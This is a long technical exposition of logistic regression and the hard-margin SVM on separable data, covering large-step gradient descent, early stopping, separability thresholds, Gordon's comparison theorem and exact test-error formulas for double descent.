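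Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* that a step size η large enough to cause oscillation can lead to a lower final loss. After the oscillation ends, the loss falls roughly like 1/(ηt). The oscillation lasts at most on the order of η steps, so setting η in proportion to the total number of steps T gives a final loss of order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors. After a thousand steps, the loss would be roughly a millionth, constants aside, instead of the thousandth reached when η does not grow with T.

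How large η can usefully be depends on how long the oscillation really lasts. For data in two dimensions, Crawshaw and Liu proved that its length stays bounded as η grows, and they conjectured the same in any dimension. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, disproved the conjecture. For a fixed n and a small enough margin, the worst case over datasets is of order

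(log η)^(min(n, p) − 2).

Each additional interacting example can add another factor of log η, because an example that contributes almost nothing to the current step may later become influential again, possibly many times. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) proves an upper bound that is also a power of log η, with an exponent that depends only on the margin and the number of directions the data span. Setting η = 1/ε therefore brings the loss down to ε in a number of steps polynomial in log(1/ε).

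These exponents can be very large. The expression from Wen and colleagues has an exponent of 998 when n = p = 1,000, so the result describes the limit as η goes to infinity on a fixed small problem and doesn't predict behavior on a realistic one. On some data the loss never oscillates. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the margin is at least 1/√2, no two folded points make an obtuse angle, so no step lowers any example's score and the loss falls at every step for any η. The loss also never oscillates on the folded four-point data, because the two distinct points are only 53 degrees apart.

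Large steps also help when the loss includes a ridge penalty, which gives it a finite minimiser. Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025) show in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* that the number of steps then grows with the square root of the problem's condition number (the ratio of steepest to flattest curvature) rather than the condition number itself.

### A good margin long before the best one

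No one trains until t = 10⁵⁶, so the SVM may not be the right object to study. In the reweighted example, the margin after the smallest possible first step is 1.04, which is 74 per cent of the maximum, so a classifier can have a large margin even when its direction is far from the SVM's.

Shamir (2021), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, proves a general version. He assumes that the whole source of the data is separable with margin γ, that inputs have length at most 1 and that the loss is exponential or logistic. Then, with high probability, the test error after T steps is at most of order

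1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n),

up to logarithmic factors, at every T simultaneously. The bound improves until T reaches about n and then stays where it is, however long training continues. No algorithm can do essentially better than 1/(γ²n) in this setting. The result holds for gradient flow, gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few random examples per step.

The proof compares w(t) with a multiple of the SVM direction. Suppose the average training loss has reached ε. A vector of length log(1/ε)/γ along the SVM direction has a loss at least that low, and convexity implies that w(t) is at most twice as long. For the average loss to be ε, most examples must have scores not far below log(1/ε). Dividing these scores by the length of w(t) gives margins of nearly γ/2. More precisely, for any α between 0 and 1, all but a fraction (γ²T)^(−α) of the examples have a margin of at least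 (1 − α)γ/2. For γ = 0.1, T = 10⁶ and α = 1/2, at most 1 per cent of the examples have a margin below 0.025.

"Never overfit" refers to this bound, which rests on strong assumptions, including that the data source has no label noise. Like Sutherland's margin bound, it stops shrinking in the proportional limit. For features with an average square of 1, the second term becomes about κ/γ², where γ is the margin before the inputs are rescaled to length 1. So the theorem does not rule out a peak in the test error as p varies, even for separable sources.

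Shamir's argument is about margins and doesn't establish how closely w(t) aligns with the SVM solution early on. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) studies the cosine of the angle between them. In Bao's simulations, the cosine rises quickly and then levels off while the length of w is still growing slowly. He proves that, with small steps, the cosine at first rises like a constant plus log log t, and that this form is tight.

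Bao's theorem guarantees only weak alignment, up to a cosine of about γ in general (for inputs of length at most 1) and about √γ for favourable datasets. With γ = 0.1, those limits are angles of 84 and 72 degrees. The constants are a bigger problem. For γ = 0.1, the time the theorem gives as sufficient to raise the cosine from 0 to 0.1 is more than exp(exp(199)), so it does not explain the fast alignment in the simulations. Bao describes the low limit on the cosine as an open problem that will probably require further assumptions about the data.

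### Noisy labels favour stopping earlier

If the labels contain noise, the classes overlap in the population even when p is large enough to make the training set separable. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case. The features are Gaussian, with any covariance matrix of finite trace. The label is positive with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w*·x)) for some true weight vector w*, which is the model that logistic regression assumes. The features vary in at least n directions, so the training data are separable.

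They show that, for every problem of this kind, the test loss of gradient descent stopped at the right moment approaches the best possible as n grows. Its predicted probabilities also approach the true ones, a property called calibration. If training continues forever, the test loss goes to infinity for the reason given above, and the predicted probabilities all go to 0 or 1. The calibration error then cannot vanish, because the true probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

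Shortening w after training could repair part of this damage, because it changes the probabilities without moving the boundary. But the boundary itself can also be worse. Wu and colleagues consider problems in which only k features carry the signal and the number of features is of order n log n. With high probability, every classifier that fits all the training labels then has a test error at least a constant times 1/√(log n) above the best possible. Squaring the size of the training set, from a thousand examples to a million, lowers this bound by a factor of only √2. Reaching a small excess error with such a classifier therefore takes exponentially many examples, while early stopping needs only polynomially many.

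In a simulation with 2,000 features, 1,000 examples and feature variances that fall off like 1/i², test loss and test error were low partway through training and rose as the classifier began to fit every label. In the CIFAR-10 run, by contrast, test error kept falling.

The theorems' weak point is their stopping rule. In one version, training stops when the training loss first drops to that of the true weights w*, which are unknown in practice, so the theorems describe what a perfectly tuned stopping time can achieve. In practice, a validation set can be used to choose when to stop. If the aim is good probabilities, the validation loss is the right quantity to monitor. Soudry and colleagues' advice against relying on it applies when only the predicted labels matter.

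The lower bound on the test error also covers only a class of problems. Wu and colleagues do not dispute other papers that prove benign overfitting for the SVM under different assumptions. They conjecture that the SVM's excess error does not vanish in some of their problems, but the lower bound they prove does tend to zero, though slowly.

Early stopping works much like a ridge penalty. Wu and colleagues compare w(t), started from zero, with the minimiser of the loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², setting λ = 1/(ηt). For any smooth convex loss and small enough steps, the angle between the two vectors is at most 45 degrees, and w(t) is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the minimiser. On separable data both eventually point in the SVM direction. If the support vectors span the data, some choice of λ for each t makes the distance between the two vectors tend to zero, even though both grow without bound.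 If they don't, the distance can go to infinity. This happens with two points at (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), where 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1, which is the same kind of exceptional dataset as before.

### Delayed generalisation near the separability threshold

Stopping early can also be a mistake. In 2022, researchers training small transformers on modular arithmetic noticed that a network could fit its training data perfectly while doing no better than chance on new examples, then become almost perfect on those too after much more training. They called this grokking. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, reproduce it with a linear classifier on Gaussian data.

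In the simplest case, one feature equals the label exactly, and every other feature is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. After folding, the first feature is 1 for every example. Let b be the weight on it and S the vector of weights on the noise. The score of a new folded example is b plus a Gaussian term with standard deviation σ‖S‖, so the test accuracy is Φ(b/(σ‖S‖)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Good generalisation requires b to become much larger than σ‖S‖.

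The first feature alone always separates the training set, so the weights approach the SVM direction. The outcome depends on whether the noise features alone can also separate it. For large n, they can if κ > 1/2 and cannot if κ < 1/2.

Above 1/2, a direction made of pure noise separates the examples with some margin M. The shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 combines this direction with the first feature, and b/‖S‖ tends to 1/M. Test accuracy then levels off at Φ(1/(σM)), below 100 per cent, and the test loss diverges.

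Below 1/2, the SVM puts no weight on the noise. During training, the noise weights settle at a finite value while b grows like log t, and the accuracy tends to 100 per cent. But just below 1/2 the noise features almost separate the training set, so S settles at a very large value. If σ is also large, S gets there quickly, because σS moves σ² times faster than the unscaled weights would. The classifier then fits nearly all its training examples using the noise, and b takes a long time to catch up. The delay is long only when the ratio is just below 1/2 and σ is large.

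Beck and colleagues solve a version with only two training points, in which σ‖S‖ settles at

log(1/(1 − 2κ))/(2(1 − κ)).

This value of b is 1.3 at κ = 0.4, 3.1 at κ = 0.48 and 8.5 at κ = 0.4999. An accuracy of 98 per cent requires b to be about twice as large. Since b grows like log t, reaching that accuracy takes until t is in the hundreds at κ = 0.48 and in the tens of millions at κ = 0.4999.

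This is compatible with Shamir's theorem, even though the data distribution is separable and the labels have no noise. The noise features make the inputs so long that 1/(γ²n) is about σ²κ. In Beck and colleagues' main simulations σ is 5, so this quantity is about 12 near the threshold, and a bound above 1 on an error rate doesn't rule out any value.

The exact setup is special because a single feature gives the label perfectly. When Beck and colleagues let that feature vary, the test accuracy still rose late near the threshold, but it levelled off below 100 per cent, and the test loss eventually diverged. They conjecture that grokking in neural networks also happens near some critical point. Their analysis covers only linear classifiers in the limit of small steps.

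## How many parameters it takes to separate the training data

The ratio 1/2 in Beck and colleagues' example is the general threshold for labels unrelated to the features. Matching n arbitrary regression targets takes p = n features, because each equation w·x_i = y_i removes one dimension from the set of possible weights. A label only requires w to lie on the correct side of a hyperplane. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2020) point out in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* that the exact regression fits are the intersection of n hyperplanes, while the separating classifiers are the intersection of n half-spaces. A half-space has as many dimensions as the whole space, so some w can satisfy all n labels even when n is larger than p, and finding how often this happens is a counting problem.

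### Random labels

With two features, a line through the origin can produce 2n of the 2ⁿ possible labellings of n points, provided no two points lie on the same line through the origin. As the line makes a full turn, it passes each point twice, and each pass flips that point's predicted label. For four points, this gives 8 of the 16 labellings, so a random labelling is separable with probability 1/2. Exact regression on four arbitrary targets would need four features instead of two.

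Thomas Cover's theorem of 1965 covers any number of dimensions. It assumes that the inputs are in general position, meaning that every p of them are linearly independent, which holds with probability one for continuous features. Let L(n, p) be the number of separable labellings. Then

L(n+1, p) = L(n, p) + L(n, p−1).

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. When a new point arrives, every separable labelling of the old points extends to it in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating boundary passes exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point costs one dimension, so L(n, p−1) labellings have this property. A single point has two separable labellings, and repeating the recurrence from there gives

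P(separable) = 2^(1−n) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, p−1)],

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. This is also the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most p − 1 heads.

For n = 20, the bracket is at most 2¹⁹ = 524,288. With p = 5 it is 1 + 19 + 171 + 969 + 3,876 = 5,036, so the probability of separation is about 0.01. With p = 10 it is half the maximum, so the probability is exactly 0.5. With p = 15 the probability is about 0.99.

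The transition sharpens as n grows. The number of heads has mean close to n/2 and standard deviation close to √n/2, so the probability is approximately Φ((2κ − 1)√n). With 20 examples, the probability rises from 1 to 99 per cent as κ goes from 0.25 to 0.75. With 2,000 examples, it rises by the same amount as κ goes from about 0.474 to 0.526. In the proportional limit, the probability jumps from 0 to 1 at κ = 1/2.

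The count is the same wherever the points lie, as long as they are in general position. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace it to Ludwig Schläfli, a nineteenth-century mathematician who counted the regions into which hyperplanes through the origin divide space. An earlier report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), described the result as a capacity of two random patterns per weight. If randomly labelled points arrive one at a time, a linear classifier with p weights can separate 2p of them on average before it fails.

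Cover also asked how often a separable training set determines the label of a new input. The label is ambiguous if some separating boundaries put the new input on one side and some on the other. This happens exactly when a separating boundary can pass through the new input, so for a random separable labelling the probability of ambiguity is L(n, p−1)/L(n, p). With n = 20, it is 65 per cent at p = 10 and 98 per cent at p = 15. For large n and κ above 1/2 it tends to 1, so the training labels alone almost never determine the label of a new input.

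### Labels that depend on the features

Real labels usually depend on the features, which makes separation easier. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, found the threshold for Gaussian features and labels that follow the logistic model with true weights w*. Without an intercept, the threshold depends only on the signal strength r², the variance of w*·x. Correlations between the features matter only through r², because multiplying all the inputs by an invertible matrix does not change whether a separating hyperplane exists.

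The threshold is 1/2 at r = 0, where it agrees with Cover's, and falls towards zero as r grows. For r² = 5, the formula gives about 0.33, so a linear classifier with about a third as many features as examples can fit all the training labels, including the roughly one in five that the best possible classifier would get wrong at that signal strength. The width of the transition again shrinks like 1/√n, and simulations with n = 4,000 matched the predicted curve closely.

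If the model has an intercept, unequal class sizes also make separation easier. Candès and Sur considered labels that are positive 90 per cent of the time and independent of the features. The intercept alone can then classify 90 per cent of the examples correctly, and the threshold drops to κ = 0.255. In simulations, the data were never separable for κ below 0.24 and always separable above 0.28.

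Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, extended the formula to misspecified models, which is what a double descent curve needs. The p features in the model carry only a part, s², of the total signal strength r², and s grows with κ. Their threshold κ* is the solution of

g(κ) = κ, where g(κ) = min over t of E[min(H + tV, 0)²].

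Here H is a standard normal variable, and V is the label times the part of the features that carries the visible signal. For logistic data, V = YG, where G is standard normal and the label Y is positive with probability 1/(1 + exp(−sG − √(r² − s²) Z)). Z is a third independent normal variable that represents the missing features.

The function g measures the shortfall that the other features must make up once the signal is used. Rotating the inputs puts the visible signal into one coordinate and leaves pure noise in the rest. Give the signal coordinate weight t and let the noise weights have total length 1. A typical example then has score H + tV, where H comes from the noise. If the score is negative, the example is on the wrong side, and its squared shortfall is min(H + tV, 0)². So g(κ) is the average squared shortfall per example at the t that makes this average smallest, and the total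 over n examples is n·g(κ). Adjusting the noise weights to the particular training set can make up a total squared shortfall of roughly p. The data are therefore separable when p exceeds n·g(κ), or equivalently when κ = p/n exceeds g(κ).

We can check this reading with random labels. V is then negative as often as positive, so the best t is zero and g is the average of min(H, 0)², which is 1/2. If the signal is overwhelming, V is always positive, so a large t removes every shortfall and g is zero.

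The formula is simplest for a Gaussian mixture, in which the two classes are Gaussian clouds with unit variance in every direction and centres at opposite points. If the visible features put each centre at distance s from the origin, then V = G + s and the minimum becomes

g = min over a between 0 and s of [(1 + a²) Q(a) − a φ(a)] / (1 − a²/s²),

where φ is the standard normal density and Q(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a. For s = 1, where the best classifier errs on 16 per cent of new examples, g is 0.27. For s = 2, where it errs on 2.3 per cent, g is about 0.05. With 1,000 examples, about 270 features suffice for s = 1 and about 50 for s = 2.

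Those figures assume that the model has all the signal. Suppose instead that r² = 4 and the signal is spread evenly over 3n features, so that s² = 4κ/3. At κ = 0.2 the model has only a fifteenth of the signal and g is 0.42, so the data are not separable. Adding features raises κ and lowers g until they are equal at κ* ≈ 0.37. A larger model always has at least as much signal, so g never rises with κ. The two are therefore equal at exactly one value of κ, which is at most 1/2.

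Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to a finite minimiser when κ is below κ*, and converges in direction to the hard-margin SVM when κ is above it. Between κ* and 1 the SVM exists, but a regression generally cannot fit the labels exactly. Deng and colleagues compute the classifier's test error at every κ, treating the cases below and above κ* separately.

### What happens to maximum likelihood as the threshold nears

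The logistic loss summed over the training set is the negative logarithm of the probability that the logistic model assigns to the observed labels. Its finite minimiser is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate, which logistic regression software normally reports. Textbook theory keeps p fixed while n grows, and the estimate is then approximately unbiased when n is large. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression*, showed that the estimate is biased when p is a fixed fraction of n.

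In a simulation with 4,000 examples, 800 features (κ = 0.2) and r² = 5, the fitted coefficients scattered around 1.50 times their true values. The factor is 1.17 at κ = 0.1 and grows without bound as κ approaches the threshold, which is about 0.33 here. It grows because, when the data are nearly separable, few examples are on the wrong side, and lengthening w keeps lowering the loss on all the others.

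The estimates are also noisier than the textbook formula predicts. For a feature with no effect, the fitted coefficient had a standard deviation of 4.75 at κ = 0.2, compared with the predicted 2.66. A standard likelihood-ratio test at the 5 per cent level then had a false positive rate of 10.8 per cent for such features.

Both problems affect predictions. At κ = 0.2, the fitted score of a new input is 1.5 times its true score plus a random error. The factor of 1.5 alone turns a true probability of 80 per cent into a predicted 89 per cent. The random error has a standard deviation of 2.1, almost as large as that of the true scores, 2.24. At κ = 0.1 the random error is half as large. So logistic regression becomes overconfident well before its training data are separable, while its coefficients are still finite.

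Sur and Candès prove that three equations in three unknowns determine the inflation and the variance, and that the equations have a solution exactly when κ is below the threshold. The only unknown input is r, which they propose to estimate by discarding examples at random until the remaining ones become separable. The value of κ at which this happens gives r. One can then divide out the inflation and correct the significance tests. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) extends the theory to Gaussian features with any covariance. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that there are no corresponding corrections above the threshold because there is no finite estimate to correct.

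### Features that are not Gaussian

For random labels, the threshold of 1/2 needs no Gaussian assumption, because Cover's count applies to any points in general position. When the labels carry signal, the theorems cover fewer cases. Tang and Ye (2019) prove in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* that a sharp threshold exists for elliptical distributions, which share the Gaussian's symmetry but allow heavier tails, and for several models of how labels depend on scores. They assume that each feature has a stable limiting distribution as p grows, and warn that the formula may fail otherwise, for example with log-normal features.

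*Universality of max-margin classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) proves a broader result for features with independent non-Gaussian entries and for random nonlinear features of the input. In the proportional limit, both have the same threshold, maximum margin and test error as Gaussian features with the same covariances among the features and between features and labels. This is harder to prove for the SVM than for least squares because the margin is a minimum over examples, so a few unusual points could in principle determine it. The proof rules this out by showing that the number of support vectors grows in proportion to n.

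For random features, the theorem requires a smooth activation function with certain averages equal to zero, which excludes the ReLU. Simulations in the 2020 paper by Montanari and colleagues suggest the result holds for the ReLU too. Sur and Candès also simulated features that take only the values 0, 1 and 2, like counts of a genetic variant, and found the same inflation factor of 1.50.

These results all assume independent examples from a fairly regular distribution. Real features can be redundant, and if they vary in only m directions, m replaces p in Cover's count. For a given dataset, separability can be checked directly. Candès and Sur did this in their simulations by using a linear program to search for a nonzero w with y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 0 for every example. For data with continuous features, such a w exists exactly when the classes are linearly separable.

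## The exact test error of the hard-margin support vector machine

When κ exceeds κ*, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the hard-margin SVM, so the second half of this loss's double descent curve is the SVM's test error. Deng et al. and Montanari et al. derived that error exactly in the proportional limit, working in parallel and using the same general method.

Least squares is easier to analyse than the SVM because its solution has a formula. Past the interpolation threshold the minimum-norm interpolator is w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, and random matrix theory describes how XXᵀ behaves when n and p are large. The SVM solution has a similar formula only once the support vectors are known, since it is the shortest w for which each support vector's score, multiplied by its label, is exactly 1. But the support vectors depend on w, and the only way to find them is to solve the optimisation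 problem. Both groups therefore used a theorem about the optimal values of random optimisation problems.

### Gordon's comparison theorem

Let Z be an n × p matrix of independent standard normal numbers, and consider the value of

min over w, max over u of [ u·Zw + T(w, u) ],

where w has p entries, u has n entries and T is a function that does not involve Z. Every choice of w and u combines all np random numbers in a different way, so this value is hard to calculate. Gordon's theorem compares it with the value of

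min over w, max over u of [ ‖w‖(g·u) + ‖u‖(h·w) + T(w, u) ],

where g is a list of n independent standard normal numbers and h a list of p. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the replacement has 3,000 random numbers instead of two million. Apart from T, w and u now affect each other only through their lengths.

For any number t, and any closed and bounded sets of w and u, the theorem states that

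P(original value ≤ t) ≤ 2 P(replacement value ≤ t).

If the replacement almost certainly exceeds t, so does the original. Yehoram Gordon proved this in the 1980s. Mihailo Stojnic later noticed that the two values nearly coincide in certain convex problems, and in 2015 Christos Thrampoulidis, Samet Oymak and Babak Hassibi gave the general statement, now known as the convex Gaussian min-max theorem. If both sets are convex and T is convex in w and concave in u, the inequality also holds with ≥ in place of ≤. Then, if the replacement value converges to some number as n grows, the original converges to the same number.

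The covariances show where the inequality comes from. Take w and u of length 1, and add to the original one extra standard normal number, the same for every w and u. Both expressions then have variance 2. For two choices (w, u) and (w′, u′), the covariance is 1 + (u·u′)(w·w′) in the original and u·u′ + w·w′ in the replacement. The difference is

(1 − u·u′)(1 − w·w′),

which is never negative, and is zero when w = w′. So in the replacement, different choices of w have less strongly correlated values. That gives the minimum over w more chances to find a low one, and the replacement tends to come out lower. The factor of 2 in the theorem pays for the extra number, which is negative half the time.

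### From p weights to two numbers

In the visible features of the Gaussian mixture from the last section, the two class centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance s from it. Multiplying an example by its label gives a vector x_i of p standard normal numbers, with s added along the signal direction. A margin γ is achievable if some w of length 1 gives all n examples a score w·x_i of at least γ. Example i's shortfall is (γ − w·x_i)₊, which is zero when its score is at least γ, so γ is achievable exactly when some w of length 1 makes every shortfall zero.

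The root of the summed squared shortfalls is also a maximum:

√(Σ (γ − w·x_i)₊²) = max over u of Σ u_i(γ − w·x_i),

where u has no negative entries and length at most 1. The best u is proportional to the list of shortfalls. Minimising over w gives a problem of Gordon's form, because the random numbers enter only through u·Zw. It is also convex in the required sense.

Now switch to the replacement. Let ρ be the component of w along the signal, which for a w of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. In the replacement problem example i has the score ρs + g_i, so its shortfall is (γ − ρs − g_i)₊. The term h·w works in the other direction and reduces the total. For a given ρ, the rest of w has length √(1 − ρ²), and it reduces the total most by lining up with h, whose length is close to √p. Dividing by √n and letting n grow turns the sum over examples into an expectation and leaves

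√(E[(γ − ρs − G)₊²]) − √((1 − ρ²)κ),

with G standard normal. A margin of γ is achievable when some ρ makes this zero or negative. The maximum margin is therefore the largest γ for which some ρ satisfies

E[(γ − ρs − G)₊²] = (1 − ρ²)κ.

As in the last section's formula for κ*, the left side is the average squared shortfall, and the right side is how much of it w can make up by adapting to the noise in the training set. That amount shrinks as more of w's length lies along the signal.

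A new example has noise that w has never adapted to, so its score is ρs plus a standard normal number. The test error is therefore

Q(ρs),

where Q is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds its argument. The result holds for κ above κ*, although a misprint in Deng and colleagues' proposition has the inequality the other way round. Setting γ = 0 gives the formula for κ* itself.

The theorem needs bounded sets, but the usual SVM problem allows w of any length and has no solution when the data are not separable. To handle this in their full proof, Deng and colleagues extended the theorem to a sequence of problems with ever larger bounds. The values of these problems grow without limit exactly when the data are not separable. Montanari and colleagues avoid this difficulty by fixing the length of w and solving for the largest margin.

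The proof also has to show that the SVM's cosine is close to the ρ in the equation. To do this, it restricts w to directions whose cosine differs from ρ by at least some small amount. That set is not convex, but the first half of Gordon's theorem doesn't need convexity. It shows that on this set the shortfall stays positive at margins near the maximum, so the SVM solution cannot be in the set. Montanari and colleagues allow correlated features, and their hardest step was proving that the limiting equations have only one solution.

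### Two worked cases

The largest γ occurs where the difference between the two sides of the equation, as a function of ρ, just touches zero at its lowest point. Write m = γ − ρs. Calculating the expectation, and setting the derivative with respect to ρ to zero, gives two equations in two unknowns:

(1 + m²)Φ(m) + mφ(m) = (1 − ρ²)κ,

s(mΦ(m) + φ(m)) = ρκ,

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. For s = 1 and κ = 2 the solution is γ = 1.288 and ρ = 0.468, so m = 0.82. Both sides of the first equation are then 1.56 and both sides of the second are 0.936. The test error is Q(0.468) = 0.32, and the best possible classifier has an error of Q(1) = 0.16.

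When s = 0, the labels are random, ρ is zero, and the condition becomes E[(γ − G)₊²] = κ. Elizabeth Gardner derived this formula in 1988 with non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, and Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved it in 2003. At κ = 1/2 it gives a margin of zero, which agrees with Cover's count.

The table covers two cases. In the first, the features in the model carry a signal of s = 1 no matter how many there are, so extra features are pure noise. The second is the example from the last section, with r² = 4 spread evenly over 3n features, so s² = 4κ/3 until κ reaches 3.

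| Case | κ | s | Margin γ | Cosine ρ | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed signal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Fixed signal | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Fixed signal | 2 | 1 | 1.29 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Fixed signal | 5 | 1 | 2.19 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Growing signal | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Growing signal | 1 | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Growing signal | 2 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
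| Growing signal | 3 | 2 | 2.21 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

With a fixed signal, the error rises steadily. Each extra feature gives w another direction in which to fit the noise. The SVM gains margin by using these directions, but w turns away from the signal. With a growing signal, the error falls at first because both s and ρ increase. Once the model includes all 3n useful features, any further features are pure noise, and the error climbs back to 0.11 at κ = 5.

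Substituting the second equation into the first gives Φ(m) = κ(1 − γρ/s). At the threshold κ = κ*, the margin is zero, so m = −ρs and the left side is the test error. In this model, the SVM's test error just past the threshold therefore equals κ*, which is 0.27 for the fixed signal and 0.37 for the growing one.

Below κ* the logistic loss has a finite minimiser, and Deng and colleagues give three equations for its error. For the growing signal, these give an error of about 0.356 at κ = 0.25. The full error curve therefore starts at 0.5 with no features, dips to about 0.35, peaks at 0.37 and then falls to 0.09. This is a double descent, but the peak is only one or two percentage points above the dip. Deng and colleagues plot this case, and simulations with 200 examples and 600 features, averaged over 500 runs, agreed with the theory.

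### Labels that follow the logistic model

When the labels depend on the features through the logistic model, the method is the same, except that ρV + √(1 − ρ²)H replaces the score ρs + G. V and H are as in the formula for κ*, and the test error is the probability that the new score is negative. Deng and colleagues also ran gradient descent in this setting, with 150 features, and solved the SVM problem on the same data. The two test errors agreed with each other and with the formula wherever the data were separable.

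Montanari and colleagues first examined the well-specified model, in which the labels depend on exactly the p features that the classifier uses. Above the threshold, the error rises monotonically with κ, from a value strictly between 0 and 1/2 towards 1/2. They tested this in simulations with 800 features, signal strengths r of 1, 2 and 8, and training sets of varying size, averaging 20 runs per point. The simulated errors lay on the theoretical curves, with error bars almost too small to see. Because p was fixed while n varied, the plots also show that more data always reduced the error here.

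The test error of minimum-norm regression is infinite at the interpolation threshold, so it must fall just past the threshold, even in a well-specified model. Classification error cannot exceed 1, so it does not have to fall for this reason.

A second descent does appear when the model is misspecified. Montanari and colleagues spread the signal evenly over 800 features and trained the classifier on 400 examples, using only the first p features. As p grew, the error fell from the threshold to κ = 2, where the model had all 800 features, and then rose. As in regression, extra features reduce the error when they add signal the model was missing.

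The best model size depends on how quickly the visible signal grows as features are added. Deng and colleagues let it grow with diminishing returns, as s² = r²(1 − (1 + κ)^(−c)). The error past the threshold is then U-shaped, more sharply so for larger c. With c = 5, the first few features contain nearly all the signal, and in some of the paper's plots the best model was below the threshold, where it cannot separate the training data. When the signal was spread evenly across the features, the best model was always above the threshold.

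They also report that more training data can increase the test error. With c = 2 and p equal to 40 per cent of all d features, a training set of d/3 examples gave a lower error than one of d examples. This is weak evidence because their rule ties the signal to p/n, not p, so the same features carry less signal as n grows. That alone could produce the result. When the signal was spread evenly, so that the visible signal depended only on p, the larger training set gave a lower error at every model size.

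For correlated features, Montanari and colleagues replace the two equations with three, plus a condition that determines the margin. The test error depends on the variances of the features along their principal directions and on how strongly the true weights align with each direction. The equations are easy to solve on a computer, but Deng and colleagues point out that they are too complicated to show which correlations help.

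### Why margin bounds do not explain these errors

A textbook bound much like Sutherland's limits the SVM's test error to 4√κ/γ plus a term that vanishes as n grows, where γ is now the margin on the training set. With a fixed signal of s = 1, this bound is 4.4 at κ = 2 and 4.1 at κ = 5. Both exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. The bound also falls between these two values of κ, while the true error rises from 0.32 to 0.36.

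Montanari and colleagues found the same thing with logistic labels. The margin grows with κ but always stays below √κ, so the bound exceeds 1 even without the factor of 4. In Deng and colleagues' example with diminishing returns, the bound falls steadily while the true error is U-shaped. The bound does better with the growing signal in the table, where it drops from about 12 at κ = 0.5 to 3.1 at κ = 3 as the error falls, but even there it never gets below 1.

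The bound fails because the margin on the training set is a poor guide to new data in this regime. At s = 1 and κ = 2, every training example is on the correct side of the boundary and at least 1.29 from it, while new examples are on average 0.47 to the correct side, with a standard deviation of 1. Most of the training margin comes from weights that fit the noise in the training examples, and a wider model can fit more of that noise.

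Cortes and Vapnik's bound on the test error is the expected share of training examples that are support vectors. In the Gaussian mixture this share is Φ(γ − ρs), because the support vectors are the examples with a positive shortfall in the replacement problem. The test error is Φ(−ρs), so the bound is exact at the threshold, where the margin γ is zero, and becomes looser as the margin grows. For the growing signal, the share of support vectors rises from 43 per cent at κ = 0.5 to 81 per cent at κ = 3, while the error falls from 34 to 9 per cent.

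The bounds are still true, but a practitioner can't use them to decide whether to add features in this regime. A larger margin on the training set is not by itself a sign of a better classifier.

### Logistic loss against squared loss

One can also train a classifier with the squared loss, by treating the labels +1 and −1 as regression targets. Kini and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification*, derived its test error under the same two data models. For the Gaussian mixture the error is Q(s/√(1 + τ²)), with

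τ² = κ(1 + s²)/((1 − κ)s²) for κ < 1, and

τ² = (κ² + s²)/((κ − 1)s²) for κ > 1.

The factor 1/√(1 + τ²) is the cosine between the fitted weights and the signal, so it corresponds to ρ. As κ approaches 1 from either side, τ grows without bound and the cosine goes to zero. In this limit the classifier is no better than guessing, however strong the signal. As in regression, the cause is the tiny singular values near p = n.

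For the growing signal from the earlier table, the two losses compare as follows.

| κ | Logistic loss | Squared loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.356 | 0.353 |
| 0.37 | 0.368 (peak) | 0.337 |
| 0.5 | 0.338 | 0.331 |
| 1 | 0.253 | 0.500 (peak) |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| 3 | 0.093 | 0.109 |

With the logistic loss, the test error peaks at κ*, which depends on the signal. With the squared loss, it always peaks at κ = 1. Kini and Thrampoulidis found that the fraction of training labels the squared-loss classifier gets wrong can reach zero before κ = 1, so the classifier may separate the training data well before its test error peaks.

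The size of the peak differs even more. Near κ = 1, adding or removing a few features changes the squared-loss error drastically, whereas the logistic error barely changes near its own threshold. Their plots for logistic labels show the same contrast. This difference also explains why sample-wise double descent is easier to produce with the squared loss. With half of d equally useful features in the model, 0.2d training examples gave a lower error than 0.6d, because the larger training set puts κ at 0.83, close to the peak.

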